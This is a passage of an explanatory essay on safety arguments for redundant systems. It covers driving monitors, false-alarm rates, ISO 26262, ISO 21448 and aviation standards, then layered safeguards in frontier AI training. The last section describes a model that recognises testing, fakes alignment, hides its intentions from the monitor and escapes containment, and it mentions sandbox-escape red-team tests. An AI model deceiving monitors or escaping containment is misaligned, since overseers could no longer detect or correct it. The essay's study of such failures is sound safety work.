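Engineers can still use the argument if they restrict it to demands in clear weather, but they must then account separately for the risk that the car drives too fast in fog because it hasn't recognised the fog. A monitor that takes lane boundaries from a neural network, as in Synergistic Simplex, cannot plausibly be called perfect even in clear weather. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, extend the analysis to a simple channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

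The product also covers only failures to act. Either channel can brake needlessly on its own, so the two channels' false alarm rates add. Littlewood and Rushby bound B's contribution by multiplying the probability that B is imperfect in this respect by the false alarm rate it would then have. With a probability of 1% and a rate of one false alarm per 1,000 hours, this gives 10⁻⁵ needless emergency stops per hour, about nine times the bound on missed obstacles in the driving example. A needless stop usually does less harm than a collision, so the second channel may still be worthwhile, but its designers have to account for both risks.

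### What standards accept

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, sets numerical targets for hardware failures but prescribes a systematic process of development and testing for software. The standard grades safety requirements from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest level. Its decomposition rules let developers split an ASIL D requirement between two sufficiently independent elements, for example into two requirements at level B. Developers can also keep level D for one element and apply only ordinary quality management to the other, which suits a verified monitor paired with a neural network. To justify the split, they look for causes that could make both elements fail, but they don't have to measure how often the elements fail together.

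This standard doesn't cover the most characteristic failure of a learned decision module, in which the network chooses a dangerous manoeuvre without any malfunction in the hardware or code. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call protection against such choices nominal safety and found no standard for it when they wrote. ISO 21448, published in 2022, has since addressed hazards that arise without a malfunction.

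In aviation, no single failure may cause a catastrophe. Littlewood and Rushby cite a position paper in which experts from certification authorities in the Americas and Europe doubted that any development process could give enough confidence in complex flight-critical software. They recommended fault tolerance, for example through diverse and redundant implementations or a simple design. ASTM F3269, a standard for aircraft with complex functions, describes runtime assurance of the kind used in Simplex. An aircraft that follows such a standard has a suitable architecture, but its developers still need evidence for the probabilities of failure.

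### Layers around a frontier AI model

OpenAI wants to adopt similar arguments for training its most advanced models. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (OpenAI, September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI acknowledges that it will be difficult to make such cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines combine alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

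If each of these layers failed 1% of the time and their failures were independent, one dangerous action in a million would get past all three. But a model that recognises when it is being tested could appear well aligned and also leave its intentions out of the reasoning that the monitor reads. Developers therefore need to know more than the monitor's average detection rate. They need to know how often it detects dangerous actions by models whose alignment training has failed, and how often it still works after a model has escaped containment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes tests in which teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or break out of their sandboxes. If developers record which layers fail in each attempt, they can compare the number of joint failures with the number expected if the layers failed independently. As with driving, such tests can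 reveal frequent joint failures but can't rule out rare ones.
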